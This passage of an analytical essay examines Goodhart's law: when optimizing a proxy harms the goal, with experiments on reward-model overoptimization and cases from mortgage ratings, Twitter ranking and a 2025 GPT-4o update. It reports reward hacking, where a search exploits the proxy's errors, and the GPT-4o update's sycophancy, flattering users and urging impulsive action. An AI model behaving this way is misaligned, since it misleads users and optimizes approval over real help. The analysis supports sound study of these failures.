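Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses only 16 of the 20 units, and the process lowers *y* only when it has to. It can then raise *x* to 3.58 without affecting *y*, and the goal rises from 6.00 to 6.58. After that, any further increase in *x* has to come out of *y*:

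| *x* | *y* | Goal (*x* + *y*) | *y* lost per unit of *x* at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 19 |

The goal is back at its starting value when *x* reaches 4. The last quarter-unit of *x* lowers the goal by 1.75, three quarters of the total drop from the peak. The damage accelerates because each extra unit of *x* uses more resources than the one before, while each unit of *y* given up frees fewer. At *x* = 4, an institution has covered four fifths of the distance to the maximum *x* with no net loss, so it might reasonably expect the rest to be harmless too.

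Now suppose the world starts at (2, 2), where the goal is 4. The process can raise *x* to 4 before it has to reduce *y*, so the goal rises to 6. Full optimization then lowers it to 4.25. Stopping at *x* = 4 would have been much better, but the world still ends up better than it began.

Neth's first objection to Compactness uses this second case. The condition holds there, yet full optimization doesn't leave the goal below its starting point, because *y* cannot fall below 0. If *y* could fall to −5, the goal would end at about −0.7. The theorem therefore shows how much harm optimization would do if the minimum values were low enough, and in practice they may not be. A legal minimum, for example, can act as such a lower bound.

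He also objects that Compactness excludes any goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling *x* + *y* along an S-shaped curve so that it always lies between 0 and 1 preserves the ranking of states, and maximizing *x* still leads to the same poor corner, but Compactness no longer holds. So the condition can hold without any net harm, and it can fail when the harm is unchanged.

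Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximizes the goal, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, fully optimizing the proxy misses the best possible state, and if Actual Balance holds, it leads to a state worth less than the starting one. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, because the best state without any *y* is worth only 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

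Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, but it turns the problem into a question an institution could answer. In Neth's example, a university department that counts publications would have to ask whether any number of papers could make up for their having no significance at all. If not, and if its present papers have some significance, maximizing the count will eventually leave the department worse off than it is now. The department only needs to rank the outcomes to answer this question, not put a number on each.

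Neither condition predicts when the harm begins. Neth stresses that his results concern the long run, and that any short-run result would require assumptions about the path optimization takes. Under Actual Balance, the goal's value can fall from the first step.

The conditions also don't distinguish a modest loss from a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference values for doing so. The *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys an AI agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. It is typically far lower, because past human work has made the world much better than it would otherwise be. By this definition, a catastrophic agent undoes the benefits of that work. Their earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), gives conditions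 under which simple or random behaviour is safe and a very capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. With the right limit on the AI's capabilities, the same objective produces valuable results. This matches the path from (3, 3), where a moderate increase in *x* improves the world and the maximum makes it worse.

### Are such trade-offs extremal?

These failures aren't purely causal, though one could argue that they belong to the causal form because the process in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model changes the world instead of choosing among existing options. To apply Garrabrant's test, suppose the institution only selects from options spread evenly over all the feasible combinations in Neth's example. The average goal value rises from 2.1 at *x* = 0 to about 5.1 at *x* = 3.7, then falls to 4.25 at the maximum *x*. An institution that picked the option with the highest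 *x* would still pass the peak if it searched enough options, so selection alone can produce the failure.

It closely resembles the circle example. In both, a limit on what is possible barely affects ordinary options but determines which options remain at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the more general case, in which the proxy reflects only some of the goal's causes. If the omitted causes behave like the random error the institution already expected, they call the result a worse regressional failure. If the omitted causes behave differently, they call it extremal. In Neth's example, *y* stops behaving like random error near the maximum, because a high *x* forces it down, so "extremal" seems the better label. In practice, an institution that moves staff or money towards whatever it measures may also suffer a causal failure.

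### When the highest scores come from the largest errors

A search can also go wrong when the proxy omits nothing and resources are unlimited. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the earlier model, in which a score is the goal value plus an independent error, but change the error's distribution. They measure selection by the fraction of options that survive. Keeping the top 1 in 1,000 counts as about ten bits of selection, the same as choosing the best of 1,000.

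Whether harder optimization harms the goal depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an option picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. If errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, an option that scores 1.2 has an average goal value of 0.90, and so does one that scores 3. Selecting for even higher scores above 1 doesn't change the average goal value, because the extra points are all error.

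In another version, errors have a heavy tail. Every error is at least 0.1, and an error ten times as large is only about 300 times rarer. The goal value then falls as the search gets stronger:

| Score | One option in this many scores as high | Optimization strength (bits) | Average goal value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 730 | 9.5 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 13,000 | 13.7 | 0.57 |
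| 10 | 88,000 | 16.4 | 0.53 |

For example, an option that scores 10 has a goal value of at most 1, so its error must lie between 9 and 10. With the heavy tail, an error of 9 is only about 1.4 times as common as an error of 10, so the score is almost no help in telling good options from bad ones. With the exponential curve, an error of 9 would be about 22,000 times as common as an error of 10, so the few options that scored 10 would nearly all be good ones, which need a slightly smaller error to reach that score.

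With the heavy tail, the goal value approaches 0.5 but doesn't fall below it. The institution would have done better by searching less, but even a very strong search leaves it no worse off than picking at random. As with the circle, checking the whole population would give little warning, because the correlation between score and goal across all options is 0.89.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that heavy tails can also help. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable among the highest scorers. For example, if a few research projects are worth thousands of times more than the rest and reviewers' errors are modest, a project with an enormous score is probably one of those few. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, as in the earlier model, the goal value keeps rising even though the correlation among the highest scorers slowly approaches zero.

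Stronger selection on a proxy can push the goal below its ordinary average if large errors are more common among bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same variance and an average of zero at every goal value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. Selecting for higher scores then increasingly favors bad options, and the goal value falls without limit. Arbital's example of ten possible actions shows the same preference for options with erratic scores.

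El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose preferences shift towards whatever the program has already shown. The proxy underestimates how strongly past content affects the user. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal value was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a goal value of only 986. They warn that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that the version with the highest proxy score can do very badly on the goal even when the two measures are well correlated overall.

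Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study further cases in which the error depends on the goal. If both follow normal curves and the goal varies more than the error, the dependence makes little difference, and selecting for higher scores still raises the goal value without limit. They call this the benign case. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly when the goal value is small. The goal value averages 1 before selection and approaches 0, its minimum, as the selection threshold rises.

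Surprisingly, the goal value reportedly falls faster with rising proxy scores when the proxy's error has a lighter tail. Options that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001 with the heavier tail and about 0.000001 with the lighter one. However, scores above 100 are also a hundred times rarer with the lighter tail. The average goal value roughly equals the fraction of options kept, so each additional bit of selection, which halves that fraction, also roughly halves the goal value with either tail. An institution that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options should therefore care less about how light the tail is than about whether bad options tend to have the largest errors.

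The point at which harder optimization starts to harm the goal is hard to find from an institution's own records, because few past options will have had extreme proxy scores. Researchers can study it more easily in an experiment, where they can produce as many options as they want and check the goal value of each.

### An experiment with an artificial goal

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers of language models often train a *reward model*, a second program that reads an answer and predicts how much people would like it. They then look for answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is the proxy, and people's actual preferences are the goal.

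Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true value of an answer. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90 percent of these comparisons to train smaller reward models to imitate it. These smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, served as proxies.

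One way to optimize the proxy was best-of-*n* selection:

1. A language model writes *n* answers to the same request.
2. The proxy scores each answer.
3. The researchers keep the answer with the highest proxy score.
4. The gold model scores that answer.

As *n* increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the search by the distance between the language model's ordinary answers and the selected ones. For best-of-*n* selection, this distance is ln(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It is about 10 for the best of 60,000 answers, or 14.4 bits, slightly less than the 15.9 bits that log₂(*n*) gives.

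The gold score closely followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of this distance and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the eventual decline. The curve peaks when *d* is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value when *d* is twice as large. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at about the best of 150 answers and returns to its starting value only at about the best of 24 million. The researchers chose the form of the curve using data up to the best of 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to the best of 60,000.

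With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to write answers with higher proxy scores. The gold score again rose and then fell, but the model had to move much further from its original answers before either happened. Bits are therefore a useful measure of strength within one method, but ten bits of selection and ten bits of training may not have the same effect.

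### What kind of failure was it?

Gao and colleagues compared their results with Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms. With normally distributed errors, the regressional form alone would have slowed the rise in the gold score but not reversed it, so the reversal had to come from errors of a different shape or from another form of the law. They expected the extremal form to be mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might score answers higher for length, and a strong search would then find answers far longer than anyone would want. They also classed a proxy's failure to register relevant features as extremal and compared it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Their interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not separate extremal failures from heavy-tailed errors.

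The best-of-*n* results are good evidence that selection by itself can push optimization of a proxy past the point where it helps the goal. Nothing in the selection process is pursuing an aim; it just keeps the highest-scoring answer, as a clerk might keep the highest-scoring file. The language model writes every answer before the proxy scores any of them and doesn't change afterwards, so it cannot learn what the proxy rewards. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their results to capture the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy strategically. They warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that could.

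Its main weakness is the gold model, which only imitated human judgement. If people prefer answers that merely look good, the gold model will have learned that preference, and optimization could make answers worse without lowering the gold score. The proxies also had the same basic design as the gold model, so their errors may differ from those of a waiting-time target or an exam.

### How far a search should go

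Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affected their curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select the best answer from sets of up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any set size.

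They found that this peak grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises the largest possible gain by less than 40 percent. The pattern persisted when they made the comparisons noisy enough to reverse about a third of them. For the smallest proxy, however, the plain logarithm fits about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

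Aouad and colleagues conclude that the strength of a search should increase with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the proxy. A weaker search misses improvements that the data could support, while a stronger one risks selecting for the proxy's errors. Under this rule, doubling a search's strength in bits requires squaring the number of comparisons, such as from 1,000 to a million. If the same holds for institutions, a measure based on a few hundred past cases could justify only a fairly weak search, however easy it was to generate more options. This is an extrapolation, since Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule even with human judges.

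A proxy's accuracy in ordinary use may also be a poor guide to how well it withstands optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before they judge an answer with others that give only a verdict. The reasoning models agreed better with a gold standard on a fixed set of answers, but language models trained with the verdict-only models usually did better by the same standard. Some partly trained reward models also produced better results than fully trained ones. An institution that tests two measures on its past cases and adopts the more accurate one could therefore be choosing the measure that fails sooner when people optimize for it.

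## Does AI make extremal failures worse when only institutions hold the goals?

AI can make an extremal failure worse without having any goals, because a stronger search can raise a proxy past the point where raising it still helps. Whether it does depends on how far the institution would have searched without AI. In the earlier example of options confined to a circle, an institution that compared 7 options would do better with 130, but using a program to compare a million would leave it worse off than comparing 7 would.

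The formal conditions for harm concern whether such a peak exists, but AI can change the search in at least four ways.

### Four changes to the search

An AI tool can give an institution more options and score them sooner. It can also produce options that nobody could have produced before, or replace people who might have stopped the search early. These changes may happen together, but each affects the proxy differently.

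Online advertising provides some evidence on the first two. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Meta offers to Facebook advertisers. An advertiser writes ad text, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run.

Meta's first model for this tool imitated a set of sample ads. To train its successor, AdLlama, the researchers collected past ads that had run in several versions differing only in their text. They used these to build a reward model that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks per view, then trained the language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

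Between February and April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to an improved version of the imitation model. About 3.3 percent of ad views led to a click with AdLlama, compared with 3.1 percent with the other model. The researchers estimate a relative increase of 6.7 percent, though anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent would fit the data.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8. This made selection only slightly stronger, by about a quarter of a bit even if all of an advertiser's versions had competed with each other. The training probably contributed more, because it changed which texts the tool suggested.

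The training also shows how AI can speed up feedback. Measuring how often people click on an ad takes many views, whereas a reward model can score a new text as soon as the language model has written it. But the search then optimizes a prediction of clicks, and Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. A strong search can exploit errors in the prediction or differences between clicks and purchases. The language model tended to write texts that were too long, for instance, so the researchers subtracted points for length. They trained AdLlama only once, on old data, without feedback from its own ads, which they suggest adding in future.

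The test is weaker evidence that AI gives institutions new kinds of options, since a human copywriter could have written these texts. A better example is a chatbot that talks with hundreds of millions of people, because no company could employ enough staff to do that.

With AdLlama, people could also stop the search. Advertisers could edit or ignore its suggestions, and no text ran until an advertiser selected it. By contrast, at the software company that set a target for merged pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as AI did more of the reviewing. Nobody knows whether people would have objected to any of the changes they didn't review. But people also limit a search by being slow. A committee with time to read 130 proposals stops at 130, even if no member suspects that searching further would do harm.

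Jiang and colleagues don't report purchases, so their test cannot show whether the advertisers' goal improved along with the proxy. They also say their measure leaves out the creativity of ads and the variety that users see. They compared two AI models rather than AI with people working alone. All of the researchers are current or former Meta employees. The test does show that a company can train a model directly on a commercial measure and raise that measure in ordinary use.

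Three larger cases provide more evidence about failure. They involve different amounts of AI, but in all of them people and firms hold the goals.

| Case | Proxy | Goal, and who holds it | Search process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | Credit ratings | Investors want their money back | Bankers who design securities with rating software |
| Twitter's timeline in 2023 | Predicted engagement | Users want posts they value | A program that ranks posts |
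| The GPT-4o update of 2025 | Users' ratings, among other signals | OpenAI and its users want helpful answers | Training that rewards high-scoring answers |

### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, banks turned risky mortgages into securities rated AAA, the highest credit rating. A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower or security is to pay what it owes, and AAA means the agency sees almost no risk. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain how this was possible.

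In their simplest example, a bank pools two bonds, each of which should pay $1 but has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bank then sells two claims on the pool, called *tranches*. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, this happens 1 percent of the time, and the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche is as risky as either bond. With a correlation of 0.2 between the defaults, it fails 2.8 percent of the time. Its safety depends on how often borrowers default at the same time, which is hard to estimate.

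Banks could also pool the riskier tranches from many deals and divide them up again. According to Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, deals backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6 percent of the market in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

Before an agency began its formal review, the bankers who arranged these deals could see how changing a deal would affect the amount of AAA debt it could issue, because the agencies shared their rating models. Fitch offered its model as a downloadable spreadsheet. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Standard & Poor's gave arrangers its software free of charge.

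Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 531 deals backed by corporate loans, so their figures are only indirect evidence about mortgage deals. In 85 percent of the deals, the loans had an average rating of B, well below investment grade. Yet 71 percent of the securities, by value, were rated AAA. Nearly two thirds of the deals used one of four combinations of ratings. They speculate that arrangers were following a standard model to get the highest ratings at the lowest cost.

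Coval and colleagues used a simulation to show how fragile such ratings could be. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and divided every pool into three tranches. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second pool and divided that in the same way. The table shows what ratings the tranches would deserve if the bonds were riskier than assumed:

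| Bonds' chance of default | Senior tranche, original pool | Middle tranche, second pool | Senior tranche, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as assumed) | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB range | AAA |
| 10% | A range | Below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | BBB range | Below the scale | B range |

At a 10 percent chance of default, the middle tranche of the second pool loses half its expected payment, while the senior tranche of an original pool loses only 0.01 percent. Both started with the same rating. An arranger who wanted only AAA ratings had no reason to prefer the safer security, and re-pooling allowed more of the riskier debt to qualify.

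The agencies' assumptions were wrong. According to the head of an investment firm, Fitch said on a call in March 2007 that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch also said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period. House prices fell, and many borrowers then owed more than their homes were worth. Because pools often contained mortgages from similar areas and years, defaults were also more closely correlated than the ratings implied.

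Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 tranches rated by Moody's that were downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of them had been AAA. By February 2009, financial institutions had written off $218 billion on pools of asset-backed securities, mostly tied to housing, which was 42 percent of all their write-downs in the crisis.

The failure was extremal in both of the ways Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The models were too simple, which mattered little for an ordinary bond but a great deal for a tranche whose rating depended on precise estimates. Falling house prices were also a regime change the models had not allowed for.

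The adversarial form contributed too. Arrangers earned fees from the deals, and the issuers of the securities, not the investors, paid for the ratings. An issuer could also choose the most generous agency, a practice known as *rating shopping*. After adjusting for the type of security and its year of issue, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that a tranche with only one rating was about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than one with three. But 86 percent of tranches had two or three ratings, and the agencies usually agreed. Rating shopping therefore probably explains less of the collapse than errors that all the agencies made.

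The failure was also partly causal, because the search for highly rated securities was changing the market that the rating models were supposed to describe. According to Coval and colleagues, demand for loans to put into the pools made borrowing cheaper and fuelled the housing boom, while the credit quality of borrowers declined.

The arrangers did all this without AI, using ordinary software, and the goals belonged to banks, agencies and investors. The corporate-loan deals also show that a strong search for high ratings doesn't always end in collapse. Their arrangers had free rating software too, but by early 2009 those deals had been downgraded less severely than the mortgage deals. Benmelech and Dlugosz warned that a deeper recession could still damage them. Until then, the damage depended heavily on whether the models' assumptions failed for the loans in each deal.

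### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Twitter, now called X, ranks posts by predicting how each user will react to them. In April 2023, it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company treats engagement as a sign of what people want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by asking users directly.

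In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed, matching the chronological timeline that Twitter offered as an alternative to its ranked one. Participants then read all the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

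Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations of the answers about chronological posts. Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06, but rated them lower among political posts, by 0.18. The ranked posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political posts. They contained more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about the other side.

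Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks the posts they see. The ranking therefore raised a measure the company watches, but it did little to give users what they said they wanted and made the political posts they saw worse.

This could be an extremal failure. Perhaps posts with moderate engagement are interesting, while those with the most are often infuriating. But the audit compares only a ranked timeline with an unranked one, so it cannot show whether satisfaction rose and then fell as the ranking grew stronger. Noise in the engagement measure could explain why users gained so little overall, but not, by itself, why ranked political posts did worse than chronological ones. For political posts, engagement and satisfaction may diverge at every level of engagement, not only the highest.

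People who write posts may also learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it, which would add an adversarial failure. The audit covered only one point in time, so it could not measure this. Any such change in posts would affect both timelines, since the same accounts can appear in each.

The researchers also tried a different proxy. They took the roughly 20 posts each person had rated and ranked them by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This timeline contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore serve their preferences better without making them more tolerant.

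The study has other limitations. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating 20 posts in a row is different from scrolling past them. The ranking also influenced the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

The audit's main limitation for the question of AI is that its baseline, a chronological list, involves almost no search. The audit therefore shows the effect of ranking by engagement, but not how much of that effect comes from a sophisticated prediction program. Researchers could find out by comparing Twitter's program with a simpler ranking, such as one that sorts posts by number of replies.

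### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

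OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the user ratings to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

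OpenAI had also checked the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions, gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was relying on automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgement.

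The A/B test was a poor check because its errors were probably similar to those of the proxy used in training. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same in a test.

The extremal form fits this case reasonably well. OpenAI notes that user ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Among ordinary answers, the ones people like may well be more helpful. Training can push a model beyond ordinary answers, towards ones that please people without helping them.

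The failure could also be partly causal, because OpenAI changed the model instead of choosing among answers it already gave. To tell the forms apart, the company could have used the old model to generate many answers to each question and picked those with the highest predicted user rating. If those answers were also sycophantic, selection alone would be enough to produce the problem. Neither explanation describes such a test or gives figures for how much users' ratings rose or how much more the model flattered them.

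The case can be explained without an adversary. The users who clicked thumbs-up were giving their opinion, and the model need not have wanted their approval. Training made highly rated kinds of answers more likely, apparently including flattery.

AI let the failure spread quickly, because one update changed how ChatGPT answered a very large number of people within about two days. But the company also noticed quickly, by Sunday 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Investors in mortgage securities, by contrast, could believe for years that the ratings were sound, because few borrowers defaulted while house prices were rising. Faster feedback can therefore cause an extremal failure, but it can also limit one if some of the feedback is about the goal and somebody acts on it.

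AI had not removed the testers who might have stopped the update, either, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than its measurements.

### What would isolate AI's effect?

In these cases, the goals of people and firms were enough to explain why they optimized a proxy and why the results counted as a failure. The mortgage case is the strongest evidence that extremal failures don't require AI, and its documented losses were enormous. But the three cases can't show how much worse AI makes these failures. They differ in their proxies, the money at stake, the number of people affected and how soon anyone could tell whether the goal had been met. Any of these differences could matter more than the amount of AI involved.

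A better comparison would change only the search and keep the proxy, the goal and the rewards the same. Meta's advertising test comes closest because it assigned advertisers at random and used the same measure for both groups. It would also need a group that wrote ads without AI, and several groups whose AI tools compared different numbers of texts, such as 10, 1,000 and 100,000. Researchers would measure purchases, minus refunds, without letting anyone use those figures to choose ads. If purchases rose with the number of texts and then fell while clicks kept increasing, stronger search would have caused the fall.

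The researchers should also compare human-written and AI-written ads with equal click rates, such as 4 percent. If both kinds lead to equally many purchases, AI has only made that click rate easier to reach, and an institution could respond by searching less. If the AI-written ads lead to fewer purchases, the tools have found texts that attract clicks in a less useful way, which would be a reason to change the measure or restrict what the tools may write.

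The other changes would need separate trials. Some groups could receive results every hour and others every week, with the same number of ads to choose from. Some could have a reviewer who reads the ads without seeing their scores and can end the search. Without separate trials, a company might blame the number of ads for a failure that happened because nobody was reading them.

Estimating the effect on purchases as precisely as the effect on clicks would take roughly 20 times as many views if one click in 20 leads to a purchase. Meta's estimate for clicks was already imprecise with almost 35,000 advertisers, so a smaller company probably couldn't run this experiment.

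A short trial would also miss failures that appear only in rare conditions. Ten weeks of data on AAA mortgage securities in 2005 would probably have shown no problem. Researchers could study such failures with a simulation instead. They could give experienced bankers and an AI tool the same pool of loans and the same pre-2008 rating model, ask both to design securities with a given share of AAA debt, and then test the designs under a range of falls in house prices. If the AI tool's securities failed after smaller falls than the bankers' did, AI would have made the extremal failure worse, even though both had met the same target.

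## What keeps institutional optimization within bounds?

An institution that can search harder does not have to. There is a good case that AI need not widen the gap between proxies and goals, because AI also improves measurement and institutions already face limits. Many stop searching once they find an acceptable option. Laws set minimum standards for things that no target covers. A firm whose measures drift too far from its goals may lose customers, and a government in the same position may lose an election.

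### Better measurement

Suppose a hospital group compares its clinics by patients' written comments, and staff have time to read only 100 of the 10,000 comments each clinic receives. If a program reads all of them as well as staff would, no clinic gets a high score just because staff happened to pick comments from its happiest patients. This reduces the regressional shortfall, as averaging several tests did in the earlier model.

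However, reading the comments helps only with what they describe. Patients who gave up and went home may leave no comment, so reading every comment won't show how many there were. In Neth's example, a process can measure one of two features perfectly and still drive the other to zero.

More precise measurement can even make an institution more likely to sacrifice something it doesn't measure. Suppose two staff rotas at a clinic differ by 3 minutes in average waiting time, but the clinic's records are accurate only to within 10 minutes. The manager can't tell which rota is faster, so she picks the one that nurses say gives patients more time with a doctor. Once software times every visit, she can tell. If the other rota is faster and her bonus depends on waiting times, she now has a reason to ignore the nurses.

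Economic theory suggests that rewards should be weaker when a measure captures the goal imperfectly. According to John and colleagues, this explains why so many firms pay fixed wages rather than tying pay to measured performance. If AI makes a measure less noisy but no more complete, managers may feel justified in attaching larger bonuses to it, even though the measure still omits parts of the goal, which is a reason to keep bonuses small.

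AI could also measure things that nobody tracked before. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Even a crude measure of these subjects would reduce the pressure to cut them. But people can game each new measure too, and testing more subjects achieves little if pupils cheat on every test. Neth adds that a set of proxies can still miss a feature that nobody can measure.

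Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a more ambitious approach, in which the institution keeps changing its proxy. At each stage, it finds the feature where extra resources would add most to the goal and the one where they would add least. It puts these two in the proxy and holds the other features constant. Under their assumptions, repeating this leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the institution must be able to measure every feature and its effect on the goal, in which case it would hardly need a proxy.

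### Stopping at "good enough"

The American social scientist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Manheim recommends it to avoid over-optimization. For example, salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than salespeople who earn more for every extra sale.

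A faster computer doesn't make this kind of search any stronger. In the earlier example of options confined to a circle, suppose an institution accepts the first option with a proxy score of at least 2.1. It will look at about 130 options on average and get an average goal value of about 1.4, whereas taking the best of a million would give it only about 0.6. An AI tool that could produce a million options would just find an acceptable one sooner. But this depends on where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 2.9, the same tool would search through about a million options.

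Thresholds also move. A firm that only wants to cover its costs can stop at a fixed score, but one that wants to be in the top tenth of its industry must search harder whenever its rivals do. If the firm and its rivals all adopt AI, the score each needs to reach the top tenth will rise.

A limit can also become a target. Regulators capped the hours that airline crews may work, which required airlines to record them. According to Manheim, airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before airlines recorded their hours. Scheduling software could make it easier to fill every permitted hour.

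Satisficing also gives up worthwhile improvements. Manheim gives the example of climate policies that limited total emissions, which left nobody with a reason to do more once they had met the target. He suggests that a moderate emissions tax might have worked better, because it would have kept rewarding further cuts without offering an unlimited reward for gaming the system.

### Minimum standards

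If full optimization pushes unmeasured attributes to their lowest possible value, a law can help by raising that minimum. In the earlier example of a recommendation website, maximizing revenue and engagement lowered diversity and community well-being from 6 each to 0, and the total value from 18 to 14.1. If the law required diversity and well-being to stay at 3 or above, a stronger search could not push them any lower. Revenue and engagement would reach only 6.4 each, and the total would be 18.8, slightly higher than at the start even though diversity and well-being would have halved.

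Legal limits work only for features that legislators thought to protect. If the law covered diversity alone, the company would still push well-being to 0, and the total would fall to 16.5. Someone must also be able to tell when a company has broken the rule. A fire inspector can count exits, but judging whether a website shows a wide enough range of content is harder. If the law defines diversity as the number of topics on a page, that number becomes another proxy, and a program can find the easiest way to reach the required number.

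Institutions may also treat the minimum as the normal level. Medicare, for example, has never reduced insurers' risk scores by more than the legal minimum.

### Customers, rivals and voters

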